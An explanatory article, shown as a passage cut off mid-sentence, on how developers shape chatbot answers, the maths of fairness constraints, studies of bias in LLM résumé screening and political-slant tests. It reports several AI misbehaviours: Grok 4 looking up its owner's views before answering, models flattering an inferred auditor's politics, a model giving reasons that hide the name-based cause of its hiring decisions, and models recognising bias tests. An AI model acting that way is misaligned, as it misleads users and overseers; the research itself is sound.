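# Deliberate Steering of AI Outputs and Ordinary Fairness Engineering

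## Where a developer can change a model's answers, and what is disputed

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and the ordinary software around it. The company that builds it decides what text the model learns from, how to train it to behave, what instructions it receives with each question and which of its answers reach the user. Some of these decisions affect what the chatbot tells people about politics, race, sex and religion. Critics call these decisions political, while the companies mostly call them work on fairness, safety or accuracy, often when describing the same piece of engineering.

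### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose a user types "Should immigration be reduced?" The answer depends first on pre-training, in which the developer runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) describes the goal as assigning each sequence of words a probability as close as possible to its probability in real human writing. So what people have written about immigration, and which parts of it the developer collected or threw away, affect how likely the model is to follow the question with a point about wages, a point about refugees or a slur. This stage produces a base model, which is not yet a chatbot. Given the question, it might continue with three more questions, as if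 the text were an opinion poll. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three US advocacy groups, note in a joint comment to a federal agency that models at this stage behave strangely and cannot do many useful tasks.

Post-training, which means all the later training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by showing the model written examples of good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Resnik describes step by step. The model writes sample answers. Following the developer's instructions, human raters mark the answers good or bad, or rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from those ratings to predict which answers raters prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant's parameters to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. The adjustment includes a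 penalty for straying too far from the original model, because without it the assistant can start producing gibberish that scores well.

How an assistant answers a question about immigration depends heavily on the instructions given to its raters. If they favour a survey of the arguments, or a polite refusal, the assistant learns to respond that way. OpenAI said in February 2023 that its raters trained ChatGPT to decline to give opinions on controversial political questions. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes a test that year in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, declined to give an opinion on 52 of 62 items such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and answered only 5 directly.

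A developer can change a model's answers through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user usually does not see. In one line, the developer can tell the model to stay out of political disputes or to trust one kind of source over another, and can change that line in minutes without retraining the model. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give Anthropic's system prompts as an example of instructions to avoid subjective political questions. They add that such instructions often work poorly when the bias is implicit or the language is coded.

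The software can also change the question before it reaches the main model. A separate model may expand a short request or turn it into search queries, so that "Should immigration be reduced?" becomes "Summarise the arguments for and against reducing immigration". The new wording is likely to produce a different answer, and the user sees only the original question. This kind of rewriting is best known from image generators, and it is part of the 2024 dispute over Google Gemini's pictures.

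Last, a filter can check the finished answer and block or replace it. Fisher and colleagues describe filters that use fixed lists or classifiers, which are models trained to score a text for some property. OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard score text for unsafe content, but neither scores political bias well. A filter can slant a chatbot's answers as a whole without changing the wording of any of them, for example by blocking answers that favour lower immigration and letting through answers that oppose it.

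Deliberate steering is easier to prove in a system prompt than in training. A system prompt is plain text, which a company can publish and a determined user can sometimes extract. Training changes a model's billions of parameters, and nobody can simply read a developer's intention from those numbers.

### Steering and fairness engineering

Output steering means changing a model's outputs to serve a political or social end that the developer, its owner or a government has chosen. Fairness engineering means changing a system to reduce measured differences in how it treats groups of people or how often it makes errors about them. One change can be both, because steering is defined by its purpose and fairness engineering by the measured gap it is meant to reduce.

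According to ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), developers trained early face recognition systems mostly on the faces of white men. The systems matched white men well and did worse on women and on people with darker skin, so developers improved the training sets. ZwillGen, a law firm, regards this as accuracy work because a system that performs poorly for whole categories of its users is not accurate. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is more suspicious of bias correction. When the FTC (2026) published a draft policy on AI accuracy in July, its chairman invited comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", and the draft lists "so-called 'equity'" among the objectives that can displace accuracy. By that description, a developer who collected more dark-skinned faces was pursuing a social end at the expense of the product. The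 National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.

For face recognition, the accuracy description is better, because a match is either right or wrong and anyone with labelled photographs can count the errors for each group. (ZwillGen also says these systems now work equally well for everybody, which is a stronger claim than its argument needs.) But a question like "Should immigration be reduced?" has no comparable set of correct answers to check a model against.

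### Three accusations

The oldest complaint is that US companies build progressive views into their products. Vice President JD Vance made the newest version of it on 1 December 2026, when he said that the makers of nearly every major model hold secular and progressive views and build them directly into the answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Tests support part of this complaint. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, reports a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time and Claude and Grok leaned left to varying degrees. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) also finds a left-leaning tendency in most current systems. Such tests establish political slant, a measured tendency to favour one side whatever its cause,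 but slant alone cannot show whether developers intended it, as Vance claims.

A second accusation concerns owners, in practice only Elon Musk. PolitiFact describes programmers working under his direction to remove "woke ideology" from the replies of Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* relates that in July 2025 Grok 4, asked for its stance on US immigration, searched for Musk's views before answering. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the model had inferred on its own that it should align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompts to stop this. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, complains that Vance left room for an exception for "the one guy who’s been caught doing it". The Post's result is awkward for both camps, since it suggests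 that a chatbot can lean left even when its owner wants it to move right.

Another accusation is that a government dictates the answers. China already imposes political requirements on chatbots by law. In the United States, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say that the FTC's draft would make the agency the judge of which outputs are accurate enough. They promise to object just as firmly if a later commission used the same power over climate science or vaccine safety. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* argues that with no shared standard for what a trustworthy answer looks like, technology executives decide a model's direction by default, and a federal mandate against ideological bias could become censorship.

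### Whether there is a neutral model to go back to

The most serious objection to removing whatever the company, the owner or the government put into a model, as a remedy, is that this would not leave a neutral model, because no such model exists.

Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, makes the technical case. He writes about harmful bias, such as racial and sexual stereotypes, but his reasoning also applies to party politics. To predict human writing well, a model has to capture the patterns behind it, including people's prejudices. He gives three statements that are statistically true in the United States: a nurse is a healthcare worker, a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The second is not part of the meaning, but using it does no harm. The third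 is not part of the meaning either, and it would be wrong to use it at a party to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Pre-training scores a model only on how well it predicts text, and that measure does not distinguish between the three kinds of statement.

Post-training does not make a model neutral either. Resnik argues that RLHF replaces biases absorbed from an enormous number of writers with biases inferred from the judgments of far fewer raters, whom the developer selected and instructed. The penalty for straying from the original model also preserves much of its structure. He cites experiments by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly, but still made prejudiced judgments about people based on their dialect.

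The comment from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cites Resnik and bases a legal argument on the point. It says that a language model is accurate, in the strictest technical sense, when it matches the probabilities of the language it learned from, and that a faithful copy of what people write need not be true. A base model is also nearly useless as a product, so the developer has to post-train it, which requires somebody to decide which answers are better. The comment concludes that there is no "unaltered" version to which the FTC could tell developers to return. ZwillGen argues the same way and gives an example. It asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT's third name was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford.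 None of these lists is wrong, because there is no single correct list from which a developer could have departed.

Both documents come from opponents of the FTC's draft, but the engineering they describe is not in serious doubt. Resnik acknowledges that he has no formal proof that models fail to encode the distinctions he cares about. He also acknowledges that his conclusion assumes pre-training on a huge, largely unselected body of text, and might be weaker for a model trained on selected material. Selecting the material would hardly provide a neutral baseline, though, because the selection would be another decision by the developer. Fisher and colleagues argue that a model would not become neutral by always taking the middle position, because moderation is also a political position, or by staying silent, because silence favours whichever side is already stronger.

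### Why some choices still count as steering

Every model embodies choices, but the choices are not all alike. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible, because any lasting institution pushes the society around it in some direction. The argument against a neutral baseline is strongest here, since no way of training a chatbot will leave every political opinion exactly as well off as before. But the argument does not rule out neutrality of aim. Two assistants could be equally warm toward immigration, one because raters happened to prefer kindly worded answers and the other because its owner ordered it. They would score the same on a quiz, but only the second has been steered. Fisher and colleagues make this distinction when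 they write that people who supply data and ratings bias models often by accident and sometimes on purpose. They also borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, so a developer who cannot reach it can still get closer to it or further away.

The weakness of the reply is that aims are hard to see. Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked whether a state can be neutral between ways of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that officials' aims are sometimes hidden and often mixed, which led some writers to judge the reasons officials give in public instead. Others answered that a government could give a neutral reason, such as the need for civil peace, for a policy that isn't neutral, such as promoting one religion. A company can likewise describe a political change as an accuracy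 fix, so its own account of a change is only part of the evidence about its aim. Instructions to raters, prompts and internal documents are better evidence.

A developer can also compare answers for neutrality without access to an untouched model. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval". On immigration, for example, a developer would survey people who want less of it and people who do not, ask whether a given answer fairly represents their view, and choose the answer with the highest level of approval shared equally by all sides. According to the paper, this will not always give an ideal result. Somebody also has to decide which sides to survey.

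For any particular method of changing outputs, then, there are four things to find out.

1. What result does the change aim at? It might be a smaller gap in error rates, a refusal to take sides or agreement with the owner, and the label that the developer gives it may not say which.

2. Who chose that result? For its own political bias test, which includes questions on immigration, OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard of objectivity in its own rulebook, as OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* explains. The company therefore set the target as well as measuring the distance to it. Elsewhere the choice may lie with raters, an owner or a legislature.

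3. Are users told? A published instruction and a secret one can have the same effect on an answer, but only the published one gives the reader a chance to allow for it.

4. What does the change do to accuracy and to equal treatment? Accuracy is easy to define for a program that reads medical scans with known diagnoses, harder for one that ranks job applicants, and close to meaningless for a chatbot's behaviour taken as a whole, though single facts in its answers can still be right or wrong. Nor do accuracy and equal treatment always move together. Better training photographs improved both in face recognition. A model that stops guessing who is a nurse from what people wear to a party gives up a little statistical accuracy in order to treat the guests alike.

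## Fairness constraints on automated decisions

Accuracy and equal treatment are easiest to compare in a program that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to interview them or give them a loan. If the outcomes later become known, an engineer can count the program's errors in each group and require the error rates to match. This requirement is a fairness constraint, a mathematical condition that the decisions must satisfy across groups. Researchers have proposed many of these constraints, and the best-known ones conflict with each other.

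### One screener, three definitions

Suppose an employer uses a program to screen 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified for the job, and in group B, 30 are, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 30%. The program makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, accepting 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
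|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Qualified share of those accepted | 80% | 63% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(accepted | group A) = P(accepted | group B)

The screener fails this test because its percentages differ, at 50% and 38%. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to the test. An employer could pass it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages were equal. And when base rates differ, a program that identified qualified applicants without error would fail.

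They propose equalized odds instead, which requires equal treatment of people who are equally qualified:

P(accepted | qualified, group A) = P(accepted | qualified, group B)

P(accepted | unqualified, group A) = P(accepted | unqualified, group B)

The screener meets the constraint, with rates of 80% for qualified people and 20% for unqualified people. A looser version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition on qualified people, so it protects them but doesn't restrict errors about unqualified people.

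Calibration concerns what a score means. As Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it, people with the same score must be equally likely to have the predicted property, whatever their group. For every score s:

P(qualified | score s, group A) = P(qualified | score s, group B)

This screener in effect gives only two scores, "accept" and "reject". An accepted applicant has an 80% chance of being qualified in group A and a 63% chance in group B, so calibration fails. An employer who knew these figures would have a reason to trust acceptances from group A more.

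### Why the definitions conflict

The 12-point gap in selection rates follows from equalized odds. A group's selection rate is 80% of its base rate plus 20% of the remaining share. The gap between the groups is therefore the difference in base rates (0.2) times the difference between the two acceptance rates (0.6), which is 0.12. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the program accepts unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless for selecting qualified people.

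For the clash between equalized odds and calibration, Chouldechova gives an equation that any yes-or-no classifier must obey. Let p be the base rate, PPV the qualified share of those accepted, FPR the share of unqualified people accepted and FNR the share of qualified people rejected. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p is not, FPR must differ. In the example, suppose an employer wanted 80% of the applicants it accepts from group B to be qualified, as in group A, while still accepting 24 qualified applicants from group B. It could then accept only 6 unqualified applicants from that group instead of 14. An unqualified applicant would have a 9% chance of being accepted in group B and a 20% chance in group A.

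Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove the result for scores produced by any method, including human judgment. They require that scores be calibrated in each group, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being qualified, that qualified people receive the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who are qualified, and let y and x be the average scores of its qualified and unqualified members. Calibrated scores must add up to the number of qualified people in the group, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the only solution is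 x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. They also show that satisfying all the conditions even approximately requires data close to one of those two cases.

This mathematics explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating implied about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Chouldechova checked the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found both claims correct. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a score that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

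An engineer who imposes one of these conditions has therefore picked one idea of fairness over another. The engineer can't derive that choice from mathematics, but can calculate how it affects accuracy. To equalize selection rates in the hiring example, the employer could accept 12 more of group B's 62 rejected applicants. Only 6 of the 62 are qualified, so 12 picked at random would include about 1 qualified person and 11 unqualified ones, and accuracy in group B would fall from 80% to about 70%. Random picking is close to the worst case, though. If the program ranked all 6 qualified people among the top 12 rejected applicants, accepting those 12 would correct 6 mistakes and make 6 new ones, and accuracy would stay at 80%.

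### Where engineers intervene

Hiding the group from the program seldom works, because other facts in the file, such as a postcode or a first language, often reveal it. Hardt and colleagues call this problem "redundant encodings". So engineers change the data, the training or the final decision rule.

Reweighting changes the data by counting some past cases more heavily than others, so that group and outcome are no longer related. Of the 200 applicants in the example, 80 are qualified, which would be 40 per group if qualification were unrelated to group. Each qualified person gets a weight of 40/30, or 1.33, in group B and 40/50, or 0.8, in group A. Unqualified people get 0.86 in group B and 1.2 in group A. The program then learns from records in which both base rates are 40%. The method takes little computation and works with almost any learning algorithm, but it guarantees nothing about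 the finished program's decisions. *End-To-End Bias Mitigation* (2021) presents fair training algorithms as a response to the limits of working on the data alone.

Training normally adjusts a program to minimize its errors. An engineer can add a penalty proportional to the gap between groups, and a heavier penalty narrows the gap but increases errors. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, replaced the fixed penalty with a second program, the adversary. In one of their tests, a predictor guesses a person's income bracket from census data, and the adversary guesses the person's gender from the predictor's output. Training pushes the predictor to guess income well and to make the adversary fail. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the income guesses carry no usable information about gender, which amounts to demographic parity.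 If the adversary also receives the person's true income bracket, the target becomes equalized odds. According to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022), the method substantially reduced bias on the income task.

The decision rule is the simplest thing to change because the trained program can stay the same. Hardt and colleagues take the program's scores and set cutoffs separately for each group. Equal opportunity needs one cutoff per group, while equalized odds may need two, with people who score between them decided at random. They tested this on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, using a hypothetical lender that makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them avoid default. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalized odds and 69.8% for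 demographic parity.

Equalized odds was expensive here because the scores predicted default better for white borrowers than for others, and the constraint forces a lender to be as inaccurate for every group as it is for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues regard that as an advantage. Under a single cutoff, creditworthy people in a poorly predicted group suffer for the lender's inaccuracy, whereas under equal opportunity or equalized odds the lender loses money and can reduce that loss by collecting better data.

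### Language models that read résumés

Many employers now use a language model to read applications, and the usual test for bias is to give the model the same résumé under different names. Because the qualifications are identical, base rates are equal and the impossibility theorem cannot justify a gap in results between groups. Every definition above requires the average gap to be zero.

The direction of the gap has changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to answer yes or no to a phone interview, using about 6,000 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for a distinctively black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes to white names 2.12 percentage points more often, compared with a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters in a large field experiment. None of the later models significantly favoured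 white names. Nine favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of tests. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overshot and later settled near zero. That is plausible, but they did not compare base models with their post-trained versions, and their evidence for the old pattern comes from only one model. Race and gender biases also do not always move together. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured women and disadvantaged black men.

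#### Realistic instructions and an internal fix

Tests with short prompts may miss a gap that appears in real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a standard test in which every prompt included an instruction against bias, and found almost no difference between groups. They then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location, a description of the company's culture from its careers page, and sometimes an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black over white candidates and of women over men. In Mistral Small, an open model, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

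The instructions against bias were still in place, including one that explicitly forbade discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in the text from Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted that language. Making the models write brief reasoning before answering removed the gap under Meta's description, but the gap returned when the researchers added the demand for selectivity.

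Since instructions failed, they edited the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. At each layer of the model they averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about black people, and took the difference as a "race direction" u. They found a gender direction the same way. Then, while the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation v with

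v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. In plain terms, the model processes every candidate as though they were halfway between the groups. This reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every case and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Howard or Morehouse, both historically black colleges.

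The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by half a point or less in two of the four models, by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. It also changed overall acceptance rates in the realistic setting, from 39.7% to 32.9% of candidates for Mistral Small and from 53.5% to 67.0% for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts primarily to correcting bias. But closing a 12-point gap by lifting the lower group would raise the average by only 6 points, so Gemma-3 12B probably became more lenient toward everybody. An employer also needs access to a model's internals to make the edit, which companies do not offer for their closed commercial models.

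#### How the question changes the result

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, a peer-reviewed version of work he first released in 2025, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two job candidates. Each model received a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then the same pair with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid answers, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. Adding an explicit gender field raised that to 58.9%. Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and alternating which label the man received, produced parity. Parity had to follow because the CVs no longer contained any sign of gender, so this result is mainly a check on the experiment, though it also shows that masking works when the name is the only clue. The alumni-network result suggests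 that real résumés often contain other clues.

When the same models rated each CV alone on a scale from 1 to 10, the gap nearly disappeared. Rozado reports average ratings of 8.65 for women and 8.61 for men. The preference for women therefore seems to be largely a tie-breaker between candidates the models rate about equally. The order of the CVs mattered more than gender, as the models chose the first candidate listed 63.5% of the time.

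In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) let models rank applications as tied. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When identical applications carried different names, the models ranked them equal every time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, and usually recognised the exercise as a test for bias. To disguise the test, the researchers varied the quality of the applications and spread the names evenly across them. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points. In the rankings, the effect of being listed first was at least as large as any demographic effect.

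Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, likewise found little or no bias in four models when they changed names that signal race, ethnicity or Indian caste. These results are encouraging for newer models, but Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with minimal prompts. The results don't show how the same models behave once an employer adds a description of the company and a demand to be selective.

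Asking a different question can even reverse which group is favoured. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. In every model, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of this gap came from wording, because the researchers had also described the men in terms such as "technical lead" and the women in terms such as "people manager". When both versions had the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they acted as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it made up a third to three fifths of the whole gap.

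In these experiments, several models erred in favor of women and minorities when deciding whom to interview, so the claim that language models simply reproduce old prejudice against these groups in hiring seems out of date for that decision. The results also suggest that an employer cannot assume that a result from one prompt or one kind of question holds for another. Even small gaps matter when a model screens thousands of applicants, because people who read a biased recommendation may follow it.

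### Does a constraint make the output less true?

The hiring example bears on the dispute between the FTC and the National Consumer Law Center over whether correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report the FTC's view that companies may break the law on deceptive practices if they train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. Both positions in the dispute are wrong as general rules. Forcing equal selection rates lowers the hiring screener's accuracy in group B by up to ten points, but a screener whose decisions change with the applicant's name becomes more consistent when the name no longer affects them.

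Whether a fairness constraint makes an output less true depends on what the engineer changed. A screening system produces an estimate, such as "this applicant has a 63% chance of being qualified", and applies a rule, such as "interview everyone above 60%". Only the estimate can be true or false. Group-specific cutoffs change only the rule. A lender that uses them may lose money and may face legal trouble for treating races differently, but it has not said anything false about anyone's credit. If an engineer equalized selection rates by accepting some applicants at random, however, it would be false to tell a hiring manager that everyone on the list was equally likely to be qualified, since the real figures would be 80% for group A and about 50% for group B.

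Reweighting and training penalties, by contrast, alter the estimate. After the reweighting described above, a program that knew only an applicant's group would report a 40% chance of being qualified for everyone, when the correct figures are 50% for one group and 30% for the other. If the new number is presented as a probability, it is less accurate, and the FTC's worry has some basis. The developer can avoid the problem by using the adjusted score only to choose people and the original score for any statement about them. Disclosure also helps. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception, including when a company is trying to comply with a state law such as Colorado's.

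Language models mix their estimate of a person and their rule for deciding in one piece of text. Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviewing a candidate named Tamika Williams and described her government IT experience as transferable. It recommended rejecting the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because of his government and military background. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which that model's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender and found no explanation that mentioned either. The stated reasons didn't fully explain those decisions, so preventing the name from affecting the decision makes the output more honest.

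The salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' experiment are harder to judge because an employer could use the same dollar figure as a forecast or as the basis for an offer. If the employer wants to predict what a person will earn, a lower number for women may accurately describe a labour market that pays women less. If the employer uses the number to decide what to offer, it perpetuates that difference. A developer who removes the gap makes the forecast less accurate but the offer fairer.

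#### When the record itself is biased

All these calculations assume that somebody knows who is qualified. In practice the program learns from a label, such as a manager's rating or a record of past hiring, and the label may be wrong more often for one group. Suppose 40 people in group B are qualified, but managers underrated 10 of them, so the records show only 30. The screener treats those 10 like other applicants marked unqualified and accepts 2 of them. It still satisfies equalized odds according to the records, but it accepts only 26 of group B's 40 qualified applicants, or 65%, against 80% in group A. Its true accuracy in group B is 74%.

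The National Consumer Law Center warns that systems trained on records of past discrimination in credit, housing or employment can repeat it. The warning is sound, but a constraint can still reduce accuracy. If the employer now accepts 12 more rejected applicants at random, true accuracy in group B falls from 74% to about 67%, a loss of 7 points instead of 10.

Criminal justice data has the same problem, because it records arrests rather than crimes. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have a higher recorded rate of reoffending even if they behave the same as people elsewhere. A score can therefore match the arrest records perfectly and still be wrong about who commits crimes.

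Developers cannot always tell from statistics alone which situation they are in. Hardt and colleagues construct two lending scenarios. In one, the most accurate score draws on a stand-in for race, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which directly determines whether people repay. The scores, outcomes and racial composition are statistically identical in both, so no test based on those data can tell the scenarios apart. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the inputs mean. Hardt and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to find problems that need investigation, not as proof that a system is fair.

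#### When identical treatment is the mistake

The definitions so far treat group differences as something to remove, and name-swapping tests count any difference in treatment as an error. But equal treatment can be wrong when a chatbot answers questions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of military conscription in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. US draft law applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer misinforms one of them. They wrote 16,000 questions across eight scenarios to measure whether models distinguish between groups when they should. Tests on ten models showed that this ability is separate from the kinds of fairness other benchmarks measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias may weaken it.

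Models may be taking a shortcut when they treat everyone the same. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that they can often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on identical treatment when they have to find the difference and decide what follows from it in one step. The researchers had models identify the relevant differences before deciding. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this produced significantly better results than asking for a decision directly.

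However, better results do not always mean truer answers. Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact, like the one about the draft, from questions of value. One of their value questions is whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist does more harm than calling a girl one. Many people think it does, but no official record can confirm that moral judgment, and a developer who trains a model to answer yes has chosen a value for it.

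## How political slant is measured, and what a measurement can prove

Engineers can count a hiring program's errors against a record, but most political questions have no such record. To measure whether a chatbot leans left or right, researchers have to compare its answers with something else, such as a quiz's scoring key, the votes of political parties or the opinions of readers, and their choice can greatly affect the result. In 2026 an American newspaper and a Swedish research team each tested six models, five of them from the same companies. OpenAI's model was the most one-sided of the six in the newspaper's test and the most neutral in the Swedish one.

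### Political quizzes

The simplest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The best-known one, the Political Compass Test, is an online quiz with 62 propositions that have hardly changed since 2001. For each proposition, the test-taker picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". The site converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. To test a chatbot, a researcher sends it the propositions, tells it to reply with one of the four options and scores the replies. Large chatbots usually land in the left-libertarian quadrant.

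Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' answers to political questions change with how the questions are worded and framed. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) distinguishes between agreeing with many left-wing statements and having a left-wing worldview, which also requires consistent answers across related policies. Rozado, who had published studies of this kind himself, conceded in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that forcing a model to choose from set answers does not reflect how people typically use it.

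Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured how much a model's political test results depend on how the test is given. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. For each model they sampled 300 configurations, varying factors including the language, the wording of the instructions, the framing, the answer format and the order of the options. On average, most models still leaned left and libertarian, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly influenced their coordinates on the test. Making a model write out its reasoning before it chose an option also shifted its coordinates.

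They split the total variance of a coordinate C into two parts, where s stands for one configuration:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term is the average spread of a model's answers when the prompt stays fixed, and the second is the spread that appears when the prompt changes. A study that uses a single prompt can at best estimate the first term, not the second.

The site keeps its scoring formula secret, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 sets of random answers and worked out the weights from the resulting coordinates. Only 18 propositions count toward the economic axis, compared with 43 toward the social axis and one toward neither, so each economic answer carries more weight. By their figures, the scores of a model that answered at random would have a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, so chance alone could place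 the model noticeably left or right of center in a single run.

A model that answered at random would average out at the exact centre over many runs with the options shuffled, and so would a model that always picked the first option. The smallest models in the study scored near the centre, possibly because their answers hardly depended on the content of the propositions. A central score is therefore weak evidence of moderate politics. The centre of a quiz from 2001 also need not match average opinion in any country today.

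A single left–right score also loses information. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) concluded that one axis is not enough, after finding that closed commercial models scored markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models whose weights anyone can download.

### Answers that change with the asker

Language models often adapt their answers to the user's apparent views, a tendency called sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether this affects scores on political quizzes. They gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered one of the Pew sets,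 so they could calculate which party's answers were closer to each model's.

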